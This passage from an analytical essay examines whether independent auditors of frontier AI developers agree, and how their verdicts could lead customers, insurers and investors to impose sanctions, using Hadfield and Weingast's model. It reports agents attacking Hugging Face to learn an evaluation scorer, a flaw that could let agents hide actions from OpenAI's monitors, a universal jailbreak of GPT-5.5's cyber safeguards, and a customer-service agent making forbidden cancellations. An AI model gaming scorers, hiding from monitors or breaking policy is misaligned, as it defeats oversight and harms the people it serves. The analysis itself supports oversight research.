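METR's own estimates varied much more than that. The multiple ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR assumed the difficulty of benchmark tasks was distributed, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). It was only 1.4 when METR included other developers' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The system-card figures below come from thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

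| Estimate | Multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 |
| Anthropic, Haiku 5.5 system card | About 1.7 |
| METR, main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, with other developers' models | 1.4 |
| METR, overall judgment | About 2 (1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it) |

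METR's main estimate is therefore closer to Anthropic's than to several of METR's own alternatives, as we would expect if METR and Anthropic agreed because they had made the same choices. METR used Anthropic's index and data, and two Anthropic researchers met its staff often, did some of the analysis and commented on the work. METR believed these two knew the most of anyone at the company about measuring the acceleration. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that METR had complete independence to form its own conclusions. That may well be true, but a flaw in the index could still affect METR's estimate.

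The verdicts differed more than the measurements. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic described the speedup from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

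METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but says they had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold by then. An Associated Press story published by KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

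METR and Anthropic thus agreed about the risk and had almost the same measurement, but publicly disagreed about the threshold. When an uncertain estimate is this close to a pass criterion, a tiny difference can reverse the verdict. Yet METR's verdict hardly differs from Anthropic's private one, since both thought it plausible that the company had passed a factor of two. The larger gap was between what Anthropic told METR and what it told the public, and an auditor who had only the public version could not have found it.

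The threshold is also ambiguous about whether to count all progress or only AI's contribution, so two auditors who accepted every figure could still disagree. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration in October. If the pace had doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old pace. An auditor who counted only AI's contribution would find Anthropic just short of the threshold, while one who counted all progress would find that it had reached it. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, from her reading of the assessment and Anthropic's policy, the company seemed to have crossed the threshold already.

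METR's staff were not unanimous either, though most thought that a doubling was likely. They had already split over a related question in July, when Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, concluded that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's effective output and others at METR disagreed. Kwa started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, assumed that the code was as good and as concise as before, and applied standard economic models. Even if Kwa is right, a researcher's output is not the speed at which models improve. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's employees said on average that its most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very weak evidence about the company as a whole.

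Before METR's assessment, auditors had expected a much smaller speedup. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to thezvi, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. These were forecasts rather than verdicts, so they don't count as disagreement between auditors, but they suggest how far apart two auditors might have been if only one had seen the internal data.

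No outsider can repeat METR's analysis in full, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stood against its thresholds. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), an unsigned summary, adds that one METR team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. It also reports that Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

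METR had criticised Anthropic more sharply in the spring. In its review of the company's February risk report (METR, 2026), it concluded that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's claim that the risk was "very low". Among other things, METR thought that Anthropic's survey of how staff used its models had too small a sample and overly coarse questions. But METR was judging Anthropic's argument, and could still have believed that the risk was very low.

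METR's access to Anthropic has varied considerably from one review to the next. When Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August report's chapter on misalignment, they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. They say that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. In 2025, METR and Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team both reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work, and Anthropic gave METR a draft of the team's review. If the two reviews agreed, one reason might be that METR had read that draft.

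### Joint investigations at OpenAI

In August 2026 OpenAI, METR and Redwood published reports on the attack on Hugging Face. METR estimated that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. The three reports give the same account of the incident, but their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent investigations, because the METR investigators and Redwood's Greenblatt worked together from OpenAI's records. If those records were incomplete, all three accounts would have the same gap.

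Auditors would find it harder to agree about motive than about numbers. METR thought the agents' main aim was to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. An investigator has to infer motive from the agents' messages and reasoning, which may not reveal why they acted. Having two teams read separate samples of the messages, without seeing each other's conclusions, would be a much better test of agreement.

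METR investigated the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, but its findings about these don't establish how careful OpenAI should have been. An auditor could accept all of them and still think either that OpenAI was mostly at fault for weak controls or that the attack was hard to foresee.

METR and Redwood also each sent one researcher to a joint pilot inspection of OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents, from 21 July to 11 August. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI accompanied them on site and kept its devices on the premises. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide actions from the monitors, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI told them it had patched those affecting its production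 safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

The pilot produced one joint verdict, so it can't show whether METR and Redwood would have agreed working separately. Perhaps one researcher found most of the problems, or the two disagreed about how serious some of them were. The public can't tell, because OpenAI received a 61-page report while METR and Redwood published only a broad summary. OpenAI could also redact the summary, and the terms did not allow METR and Redwood to disclose the redactions independently.

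A joint inspection may be better for finding flaws. Two researchers can divide up a large system and check each other's ideas, whereas two who work separately will probably find some of the same flaws. But the overlap between separate inspections helps estimate how many flaws remain. If two inspectors each found ten flaws and nine were the same, their lists would probably include most of the flaws they were able to find. If only one was the same, there would probably be many more left to find.

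### Tests of the same model

Outside testers of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got seemingly conflicting results, possibly because they tested different versions of its safeguards. AISI, the British government institute, tested the safeguards meant to stop people from using the model for cyberattacks. After six hours of expert work, it found a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting past them. OpenAI then said it had fixed the problem and that its other external testers had confirmed that the launch version blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks.

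AISI broke an earlier version of the safeguards, while the other testers judged the one that OpenAI launched. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) recounts that AISI was unable to run the tests it needed to verify the final version. AISI therefore never gave a verdict that could conflict with the other testers' findings. The findings also differ in scope, because it is easier for safeguards to pass a test against known jailbreaks than to withstand a search by experts for a new one.

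We would know much more if the other testers had also examined the earlier version. Their approval of the final version would be more convincing if they had also failed the earlier one, and less convincing if they had passed it, because AISI's jailbreak would then have shown that they missed something important. Transformer's Shakeel Hashim concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the repaired safeguards worked. That is slightly too strong if the external testers did confirm the repair, but it was OpenAI that reported their results.

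National institutes have come closer to running the same tests on the same models. Their international network, founded in 2024, has ten members, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). It has written guidance on making evaluations comparable. In the network's first joint exercise, in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, on its performance in several languages, and on whether it made things up when answering from a supplied text.

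Singapore's institute led a second exercise, which tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including English, French, Kiswahili and Telugu. The participants used more than 6,000 translated prompts on topics such as privacy, crime and resistance to jailbreaks, and both human reviewers and an AI judge marked the answers. The safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and the AI judge's agreement with the human reviewers also varied by language.

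This is useful evidence about the models and the judge, but it is weak evidence about whether the institutes agree. Different institutes handled different languages, so the prompts' wording and the human reviewers also differed between institutes. If French reviewers reported more unsafe answers than Japanese reviewers, the model might be less safe in French, a translation might have changed the question, or the French reviewers might be stricter. To separate these causes, some reviewers from both countries would have to mark the same answers.

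A third exercise, in 2025, tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber risks. The institutes mainly studied problems of method, because an agent's result also depends on the tools it has, the number of attempts it gets and when the tester stops it. They did not set out to judge separately whether a model was safe, so they learned how measurements can differ but not how each institute would have used the results.

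OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in the summer of 2025. Anthropic ran its alignment tests on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic found that o3 and o4-mini were aligned about as well as its own models, or better, but it was more worried about how readily GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped with misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in one set of hallucination tests, while OpenAI's own reasoning models answered more questions and got more wrong.

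Anthropic and OpenAI are not independent auditors of each other, since each gains commercially if the other looks unsafe. Anthropic's praise for OpenAI's o3 is therefore somewhat reassuring. But the companies ran different tests rather than replicating each other's. Anthropic's emphasised areas such as flattery, self-preservation and help with misuse, while OpenAI's covered jailbreaks, false statements, scheming and obedience to the right instructions. Auditors could also reach different verdicts from the same answers. If a model often says it doesn't know, one auditor could give it credit for avoiding errors and another could fail it for being unhelpful.

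### Ratings of the same companies

The Future of Life Institute and SaferAI, a French non-profit, both published ratings of AI companies in July 2025. The Future of Life Institute asked a panel of experts to grade companies on a broad range of topics, including current harms and plans for controlling much more capable AI. SaferAI judged only how well companies manage risk. They had five companies in common:

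| Company | Future of Life Institute | SaferAI |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 35% |
| OpenAI | C | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C− | 20% |
| xAI | D | 18% |
| Meta | D | 22% |

SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute both ranked Anthropic first and OpenAI second, and neither thought any company was doing well. They differed mainly over Meta, which SaferAI ranked third and the Future of Life Institute ranked last, narrowly behind xAI on the scores underlying the grades. The two organisations ranked eight of the ten possible pairs of companies the same way.

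The rank correlation between the two organisations' ratings of the five companies is 0.7, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. That is higher than the average correlation of 0.54 between sustainability agencies, but two random orderings of five companies would match at least this well about 12% of the time. The ratings were also not fully independent. Both organisations relied heavily on documents the companies had published, so a company that wrote better policies than it followed could have received high ratings from both.

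Auditors who rank companies in the same order could also still disagree about which ones pass. If SaferAI required 30% for a pass and the Future of Life Institute required a B, SaferAI would pass two companies and the Future of Life Institute none, although they agree about which two are best. Someone choosing between suppliers might need only the ranking, but an insurer deciding whether any of them is safe enough to cover needs a pass criterion.

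### Two ways to score the same records

Agreement is easier to measure between scoring methods than between organisations, because two methods can score the same thousands of records. Im (2026) compared scoring methods in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, using tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent serves the customers of an airline or a shop. The agent must follow the company's policy and can change the company's database. Im ran 2,160 conversations and recorded every database change.

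The benchmark scores an agent by comparing the final database with the correct one. Companies that run such agents usually have no correct version to compare with, so they ask another AI model, the judge, to read the conversation and decide whether the agent did well. In Im's example, a customer asks to cancel a booking that the airline's policy does not allow the agent to cancel, and the agent cancels it anyway. The benchmark fails the agent because the database is wrong, but the judge passes it after reading a polite and smooth conversation.

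The judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it judged a conversation twice, but it agreed with the benchmark on only 56.2% of conversations. If both were answering the same yes-or-no question, the average of their accuracies was at most about 78%. An auditor who only reran the judge would not have discovered this disagreement.

Two people independently labelled 120 of the conversations and confirmed 11 cases in which the agent had made a forbidden change to the database. The judge wrongly passed 10 or 11 of these, depending on what else Im let it read. A stronger model passed six. When Im gave the stronger model the policy document, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct conversations. A simple rule that checked for database changes where the agent should have made none also caught all 11.

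Eleven cases are too few to estimate precisely how often a judge would miss such a change. The simple rule also had an advantage, because it used the benchmark's information about whether to expect a change, which an auditor of a real system would seldom have. The benchmark's scoring also doesn't establish whether an agent acted correctly. Im cites a study of the same airline tasks in which 8% to 17% of the agents' database-changing actions violated policy even though the final database was correct.

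The 56.2% comes from customer service, which is too different from sabotage or bioweapons for the figure to indicate how often METR and Apollo would agree. But auditors do use AI to read long records, as the Hugging Face investigators did, so Im's finding is relevant to them. If two auditors gave the same records to the same AI judge with the same instructions, they could agree almost every time and both miss the actions that matter most.

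A different judge might not agree with the first. Im also cites a study of AI judges of code quality in which the intraclass correlation (ICC) was between about 0.46 and 0.57. The ICC is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the things rated. It is 1 if the raters agree perfectly and close to 0 if their ratings give almost no information about which items are better.

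### Experts with the same instructions

Human experts can do considerably worse. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three certified psychiatrists to rate AI responses to people with mental health problems. The researchers wrote the prompts, varying how severe the problem was and how directly the person described it. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 prompts, giving 360 responses. All three psychiatrists rated every response on eight aspects of safety and quality, using the same instructions and a calibrated scoring guide.

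The ICC ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight aspects, below 0.40, the usual minimum for acceptable agreement. On one aspect Krippendorff's alpha was −0.203, so the psychiatrists disagreed more than they would have by chance. They disagreed most on responses about suicide and self-harm, and least on those about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Jafari and colleagues had thought the psychiatrists might agree more about suicide because its safety rules are clearer.

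Much of the disagreement was systematic. Some psychiatrists consistently gave higher ratings than others, with gaps of up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, one described putting safety first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged, and the third paid particular attention to culture. The first might consider it responsible to firmly tell someone to call a crisis line, while the second might think that was likely to end the conversation.

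Jafari and colleagues conclude that better measurement would not resolve these differences, and that averaging the ratings produces a compromise position that none of the experts holds. For example, an average of 3 might come from one psychiatrist who thinks a response is dangerous and another who thinks it is excellent. For a safety decision, knowing that one of them thinks the response is dangerous is more useful than knowing the average.

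Three people are too few to show how much psychiatrists in general disagree, and another three might have had more similar approaches. The ICC can also be low because most of the responses were of similar quality, leaving little real variation for the raters to detect. But the result fits what is known about the profession. Jafari and colleagues point out that in field trials of the current American diagnostic manual, agreement between psychiatrists (kappa) ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the diagnosis, even though they had met the patients.

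The psychiatrists in the study had the same material, questions and scale, which is what a detailed operating standard would give AI auditors. They still gave different verdicts because they weighed the considerations differently, so such a standard may not be enough to make auditors agree. Auditors who test whether a model can write a working exploit should agree more, since the exploit either works or it doesn't. Judging whether a developer's safeguards are adequate is more like the psychiatrists' task, because it requires weighing several considerations.

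### One law and many auditors

The nearest legal parallel is the audit of large online platforms in the European Union. Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the Act, such as assessing and reducing the risks its service creates, and gives an opinion that is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". The first reports came out in late 2024.

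These auditors have much more in common than auditors of frontier AI do. They apply one legal text, use the same three verdicts and have a legal right to the data they need. But the Act leaves them a lot to interpret. It requires platforms to reduce risks by "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures, and two competent firms could easily disagree about whether a particular way of protecting children meets that description.

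The reports can't show how often auditors would disagree about the same platform, because each platform hires its own auditor. FTI Consulting audited X and Holistic AI audited Wikipedia, while the large accounting firms audited many of the others. If one firm gives more negative opinions than another, it may be stricter or its clients may behave worse. Comparing a platform's reports from before and after it changes auditor is slightly better, but the platform may also have changed its conduct since the previous year.

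Auditors applying the same law can therefore issue many verdicts that look comparable without providing any evidence that they agree. The European Commission could get that evidence without duplicating whole audits, by having two firms audit the same duty at a sample of platforms. Even 30 or 40 duties, each judged twice, would show whether auditors often disagreed and on which duties.

### The missing comparison

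No two outside auditors in these AI cases separately answered the same question about the same developer with equal access. METR and Anthropic considered nearly the same question and evidence, but Anthropic was judging itself. METR and Redwood had similar access to OpenAI's monitoring system, but they worked together. AISI and the other testers of GPT-5.5 worked separately, but on different versions. We therefore have no measured rate of agreement for auditors of frontier AI developers, and it would be a mistake to use one from airline chatbots or psychiatry instead.

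Anthropic could supply the first such comparison with fairly little work, because it has already collected the data that METR used. It could give the same data to a second auditor who had not read METR's unredacted report. That auditor would answer only whether the models of 15 July had crossed the early-warning threshold, and would commit to an answer before talking to METR. METR's answer is public, so the second auditor would almost certainly know it. A cleaner test would use a question on which nobody had published a verdict.

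Developers have understandable reasons to resist a duplicate audit. A second team doubles the number of outsiders who know the company's secrets and takes up more of the same few employees' time. A duplicate audit would also provide only one comparison. Even with 50 claims, the worked example of two auditors gave a confidence interval for kappa from about −0.1 to 0.5, and no developer will soon let two auditors judge 50 claims separately. But auditors could break a safety case into its separate claims and record a verdict on each, which might yield a dozen or more comparisons from one duplicate audit. Because claims within an audit are related, these comparisons would give less information than the same number of separate audits, but they would show where the auditors disagreed.

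## How separate verdicts become sanctions without a central enforcer

If a duplicate audit showed two auditors agreeing that a developer had been careless, the developer would still lose nothing until somebody acted on their verdict. Auditors classify conduct, for instance by concluding that a safeguard is inadequate. Sanctioners, meaning anyone who can make a developer worse off, decide whether to act on that classification. Sanctioning is decentralised when it results from many separate decisions to withdraw cooperation that no central enforcer orders.

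Auditing and sanctioning can each fail on their own. Excellent auditors have no effect if every customer renews its contract whatever the verdict. People determined to impose sanctions achieve little if they don't agree on what they are punishing. If five customers leave a developer over five unrelated complaints, the developer loses revenue but doesn't learn what conduct would have kept them.

### Who can sanction a developer

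| Sanctioner | What it can do to a developer | What this may cost the sanctioner |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Cancel a contract, buy less, delay a purchase | The expense of switching, and perhaps a worse model |
| Insurer | Refuse cover, exclude some losses, raise the premium | Premiums, if a rival insurer offers cover |
| Investor | Refuse new money, sell shares, vote against directors | Returns, if the developer prospers anyway |
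| Employee | Resign, refuse a task, report misconduct | Pay, shares and perhaps a career in the field |
| Public purchaser | Exclude the developer from tenders, attach conditions to contracts | Fewer bidders and a weaker or dearer product |
| Prosecutor | Sue, or bring charges where the law allows it | Staff time, and the risk of losing |

California's suit against OpenAI is an example of the last kind. When the state's attorney general spoke of a "loss of control", he was classifying OpenAI's conduct as well as seeking to punish it. A prosecutor can therefore work in both layers, as can an insurer that tests a model before setting a premium.

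A single prosecutor may be enough to sanction a developer because prosecutors, unlike customers and investors, can call on the coercive power of a court. But a prosecutor can act only if the developer has broken a law, and many of the failings auditors look for, such as inadequate testing, may not be illegal. Customers and investors can stop dealing with the developer even if it has broken no law.

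Employees and former employees can also damage a developer's reputation. Tomek Korbak's public criticism of OpenAI after it dismissed him is a mild example. Such criticism, too, harms a developer only if customers, recruits or investors care about it.

### Why a lone sanctioner changes so little

Suppose a hospital group cancels its contract with a developer because an auditor found serious gaps in how the developer monitors its internal AI agents. The group has to retrain staff on a product it likes less, while the developer loses a tiny fraction of its revenue and has no reason to improve its monitoring. The group would have been better off staying, unless enough other customers left too.

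This problem doesn't arise when withdrawing protects the sanctioner. In the economist Avner Greif's model of the Maghribi traders, merchants of the 11th-century Mediterranean, a merchant gained by refusing to hire an agent with a record of cheating, because the agent would have cheated him as well. Similarly, if an auditor found that a model leaks patients' records, each hospital would have a selfish reason to drop it, and the hospitals wouldn't need to coordinate.

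Many of the verdicts that matter most for frontier AI concern harms that fall mostly on people other than the customer deciding whether to renew, such as when a model helps a stranger make a weapon or escapes its developer's control during training. Such a customer bears the full burden of its own boycott and receives very little of the benefit, so it has a reason to act only if doing so makes others more likely to act too.

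### A seller, two buyers and a common logic

*What is Law?* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2011) presents a model in which a society could have law without a state to enforce it, if an institution with no power to punish told everyone which conduct was wrongful.

In the model, one seller deals with two buyers, A and B, in each of infinitely many periods. Each buyer pays a price P in advance for something worth V, which costs the seller c to deliver properly. In each period, with probability a, the seller can wrong a given buyer, which saves the seller c and leaves the buyer with nothing of value. Everyone values next period's money at a fraction d of this period's.

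With V = 100, P = 70, a = 0.1, d = 0.9 and c = 40, a buyer who always gets a proper delivery gains 30 per period. If the seller cheats at every opportunity, the buyer still gains 20 on average (0.9 × 100 − 70). So both buyers will keep buying from a seller they can't deter, and a buyer who boycotts for one period gives up 20.

Each buyer judges cheating by a private standard, which Hadfield and Weingast call an *idiosyncratic logic*, and nobody else can work out how it would classify a given delivery. A factory that keeps no spare stock might consider a delivery two days late a breach of contract, while a factory with a full warehouse wouldn't notice. Earlier models of collective punishment mostly assumed that everyone agreed on what cheating was.

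A *common logic*, R, is a public system of reasoning that gives any delivery a single classification, wrongful or not, that everyone knows. Hadfield and Weingast's examples include English common law, a Dutch merchants' guild and the Archbishop of Hamburg. R includes the institution's procedures as well as its rules, since the rules of evidence also affect who wins. R will not match either buyer's private standard exactly. Let r be a buyer's own estimate of the probability that R will classify conduct as wrongful when that buyer considers it wrongful.

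**The seller.** Each buyer who boycotts for one period costs the seller a profit of 30 (P − c) in the next period, which is worth 27 today. Cheating once saves 40. The seller will therefore put up with one boycotter but not with two, who would cost it 54. In general, a boycott works only if both buyers join when

dP/(1 + d) < c < 2dP/(1 + 2d)

With these numbers, it takes both buyers to deter the seller when the saving is between 33.2 and 45. Below that range either buyer could deter the seller alone, and above it even both together could not.

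**The buyer who follows.** Suppose A has boycotted the seller and announced that it did so under R. B believes that if it joins, the seller will avoid everything R condemns from then on. Joining costs B 20. In return B avoids a share r of the wrongs it would otherwise suffer, which is worth 10r in each later period and 90r in total today. B therefore joins if r is at least 20/90, or 0.22. The general condition is

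r ≥ ((1 − d)/d) × ((1 − a)/a − P/(aV))

In this model, B joins the boycott to protect its own future deliveries. It has no sympathy for A, and the original wrong may have had nothing to do with B.

**The buyer who starts.** A has to boycott for two periods, alone in the first of them, at a cost of 20 + 18 = 38. The benefit begins a period later than B's does and is worth 81r today, but A gets it only if B joins. If A believes that B will join with probability p, it needs

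r ≥ (1/p) × ((1 − d²)/d²) × ((1 − a)/a − P/(aV))

which comes to 0.47/p. If p is 0.8, A needs R to match its own judgment at least 59% of the time. If p is 0.4, it would need a match of 117%, which is impossible, so A will never start. Even if R agreed with A about everything, A would need to think B at least 47% likely to join.

Starting a boycott is thus much harder than following one. If both buyers thought that R matched half of their grievances, either would join a boycott the other had started, but would start one only if about 94% sure that the other would follow. An auditor could publish a verdict that most customers privately accept and still see no sanctions, because each customer is waiting for another to act first.

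The thresholds also depend on how patient the buyers are. If d were 0.95, A could start with p at only 0.4, as long as R matched at least 54% of its grievances. Rarer wrongdoing makes a boycott harder to start. If the seller had an opportunity to cheat in only 5% of periods, B would need a match of 56%, and A would not start even if B were certain to follow.

The model caps a buyer's loss at the value of the delivery, so this result may be less discouraging for AI than it seems, even though the worst outcomes are improbable in any one year. If each buyer would lose 1,000 from an event with a 1% chance per period, preventing it would be worth as much as preventing the 10% chance of losing 100, and the original thresholds would return. This holds only if the buyers themselves would bear the loss.

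Once the buyers have boycotted together, each has a reason to punish later wrongs. Because their standards are private and can change, neither knows whether R still suits the other. B boycotts after a wrongful delivery because, if it didn't, A and the seller would infer that B had given up on R. A would then stop boycotting, and the seller would go back to cheating.

In other models, punishment continues because those who fail to punish are punished too. Hadfield and Weingast reject this, partly because it is hard to explain why anyone would punish people for failing to punish, and partly because it presupposes an agreed definition of cheating.

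They show that coordinated punishment can be an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing course alone, but not that it is likely. If neither buyer expects the other to boycott, both will keep buying, which is also an equilibrium. The condition for the buyer who starts the boycott appears only in the 2011 draft. Their 2012 article begins with buyers who already expect each other to act, so it leaves out the earlier stage, where those who could sanction AI developers are now.

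Success is also hard to recognise in this model, because when the threat of a boycott works, the seller behaves and nobody boycotts. A year without sanctions against a developer could therefore mean that it feared them or that it had no reason to fear them, and only its conduct could show which was true.

### What a common logic needs

Hadfield and Weingast derive several attributes of R from what the buyers need to participate. These attributes resemble those that legal philosophers ascribe to the rule of law, but Hadfield and Weingast don't assume that anyone values fairness.

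R must be *unique*, meaning that there is only one R and it gives one answer to each question. Suppose instead that A and B rely on different auditors, each with a 70% chance of condemning a given act of cheating. The seller then expects 1.4 boycotters, who would cost it 37.8, so it cheats and saves 40. If each chance were 80%, the expected cost would be 43.2 and the seller would not cheat.

Disagreement also makes it harder for the buyers to interpret each other, because if B fails to boycott, A can't tell whether B has abandoned the common logic or read the case differently. Hadfield and Weingast think a system could survive some ambiguity, since buyers might wait for several missed boycotts before losing faith, but they have not proved this and suspect the limits are tight. They suggest this is why complex legal systems usually have a single supreme court. The common logic needs what they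 call an authoritative steward, who settles cases where the rules give no obvious answer.

For AI, the equivalent of R is closer to a pass criterion than to an operating standard. A rule that auditors must have 20 days with a model applies only to the audit, so two audits could follow it perfectly and still leave customers unsure whether the developer had done anything wrong. Even a numerical pass criterion can be ambiguous, as Anthropic's threshold for faster research was.

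The verdict has to be *public*, so that each sanctioner knows it and knows that the others know it. Game theorists call this common knowledge, and without it p stays low. When an auditor delivers its findings only to the developer, or to each customer in confidence, no customer can count on the others having seen them. After METR and Redwood inspected OpenAI's monitoring system, for example, OpenAI could act on the detailed findings, but customers could not because they saw only a summary.

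R must be *general* enough to cover the situations of everyone whose participation is necessary. If it protected only A, B's match would be zero and B would never join. Stating R's principles abstractly also helps, because the institution can't know in advance what each buyer will care about. A list of past decisions is of little use unless people can infer from it how the institution would decide a new case.

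This argument for generality has a limit, which Hadfield and Weingast acknowledge. If A and B can deter the seller by themselves, R need not protect a third buyer, C. In their example, A and B belong to an elite and C is a peasant. For AI, C would be anyone who could suffer from a developer's mistakes but has no contract to cancel or shares to sell. A common logic that relied entirely on large customers might be strict about outages and data leaks but lax about risks to everyone else.

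The standard also has to be stable, because a buyer who joins a boycott takes a loss now and benefits only gradually. In the example, if R matches 30% of B's grievances, the boycott saves B 3 per period, and B needs 13 periods to recover its loss. If B expected the institution to rewrite its rules after ten periods, it would do better to keep buying. The seller needs much less stability, since it only has to know which rules will apply to its current delivery. A standard that changes with every new generation of models might therefore give developers enough notice to comply but give sanctioners too little reason to enforce it.

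*Open.* Only the factory with no spare stock knows why it objects to a short delay, so it needs a way to explain its reasons to the institution. Otherwise it can't be confident that R will ever recognise its complaint, and its estimate of r will be low. An insurer or a hospital needs a similar channel, because its worries might not occur to a group of AI researchers.

Hadfield and Weingast add that the reasoning should be *impersonal*, so that the result doesn't depend on who applies it, and that the people applying it should have no interest in the outcome. A's own private standard can't serve as R, because B couldn't predict it and would expect it to favour A. For the same reason, customers would be wary of a common logic run by one developer's rivals, even if its rules were sensible.

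### Merchants without a common sovereign

Hadfield and Weingast thought their model applied to real societies. Their *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (2014) lists ancient Athens, medieval Iceland, Gold Rush California before it had a state government, and the merchants of medieval Europe as legal orders without a centralised coercive force. Athens had no specialised enforcement agency.

The merchants are the closest parallel to AI customers, since their main sanction was also to refuse to trade. At the great fairs, traders often dealt with strangers they might not meet again for years. The best-known economic account, by Weingast, Paul Milgrom and Douglass North in 1990, concerns private judges at the fairs of Champagne. A trader could ask a judge whether a prospective partner had left an earlier judgment unpaid. The judge had no soldiers to collect the debt, but he kept records, so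 a merchant who cheated one trader risked losing business with many others.

In that account, the judge mainly provides information, because everyone is assumed to know cheating when they see it. Hadfield and Weingast later added that merchants from different towns would also have disagreed about what a contract required, so someone had to classify conduct as well as report it. An auditor of frontier AI likewise has to classify a developer's conduct and report it.

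This history illustrates the model more than it tests it. *Law without the State* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2013) uses the model to reinterpret existing case studies, so the cases show that the theory can explain this history, but other theories might explain it too. A better test would compare how often merchants cheated in places that had a common logic and in similar places that did not.

Merchants in medieval Europe could also choose among several systems of rules, so the people who ran each system had a reason to make it clear and fair enough to attract merchants. Frontier AI has several auditors too, but the developer usually decides which ones to admit. Auditors competing for the developer's approval could produce quite different rules than they would if they competed for the approval of its customers.

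### Differences between the model and AI

In the model, everyone can see what the seller delivered, and they disagree only about how to classify it. Most of what auditors look for at an AI developer is hidden, and some of it, such as sabotage by a model, may be hidden from the developer too. Missed misconduct then weakens deterrence, however good the common logic is. Suppose an auditor finds 90% of misconduct, and each of the two buyers acts on 80% of the auditor's findings. The seller expects to lose 0.9 × 0.8 × 54, or 38.9, which is just under the 40 it saves by cheating, so it cheats. Better access for auditors could therefore deter cheating as much as stronger commitment from customers.

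The seller in the model also wrongs one buyer at a time, whereas a developer that cuts its monitoring budget saves money on its whole business and exposes all its customers (and everyone else) at once. If the seller saved 40 on *each* buyer and lost only 27 for each that boycotted, even a complete one-period boycott would not deter it. A two-period boycott would, because it would cost the seller 51.3 per buyer. But a longer boycott also costs participants more, so the match that B needs before joining would rise from 0.22 to 0.47.

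The model also has only two buyers, and punishment requires both, so neither can leave it to the other. A developer may have thousands of customers, and each can reasonably think that its own decision will make no difference. Hadfield and Weingast recognise the problem but suspect that it is less severe than usual, because someone who fails to punish also weakens everyone's belief in the common logic. That seems plausible for a dozen large customers who watch each other, but much less so for a small firm whose cancellation nobody would notice.

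Some sanctioners also have more power than others, which could help or hurt. If two or three big customers or investors could deter a developer by themselves, the problem would be nearly as small as in the original model. But the common logic would then have to serve only their interests. A developer could also try to keep them loyal with discounts or early access while neglecting the rest.

Hadfield and Weingast assume there are no false accusations. A buyer complains only when it sincerely believes that the seller has wronged it, and R never triggers a boycott over a delivery that satisfied the buyer. They mention that a real buyer might threaten a boycott to get a better deal, but they don't analyse that possibility. In AI, a rival could promote a damaging finding about a competitor, or an honest auditor could make a mistake.

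Mistakes of this kind are unfair, and they also weaken deterrence, because a developer gains less from being careful if it will be punished anyway. An auditor who failed every developer would deter none of them. Suppose the buyers boycott a cheating seller with 90% probability and an honest one with 20% probability. Cheating then raises the chance of a boycott by only 70 percentage points, which adds an expected loss of 37.8, and the seller again cheats.

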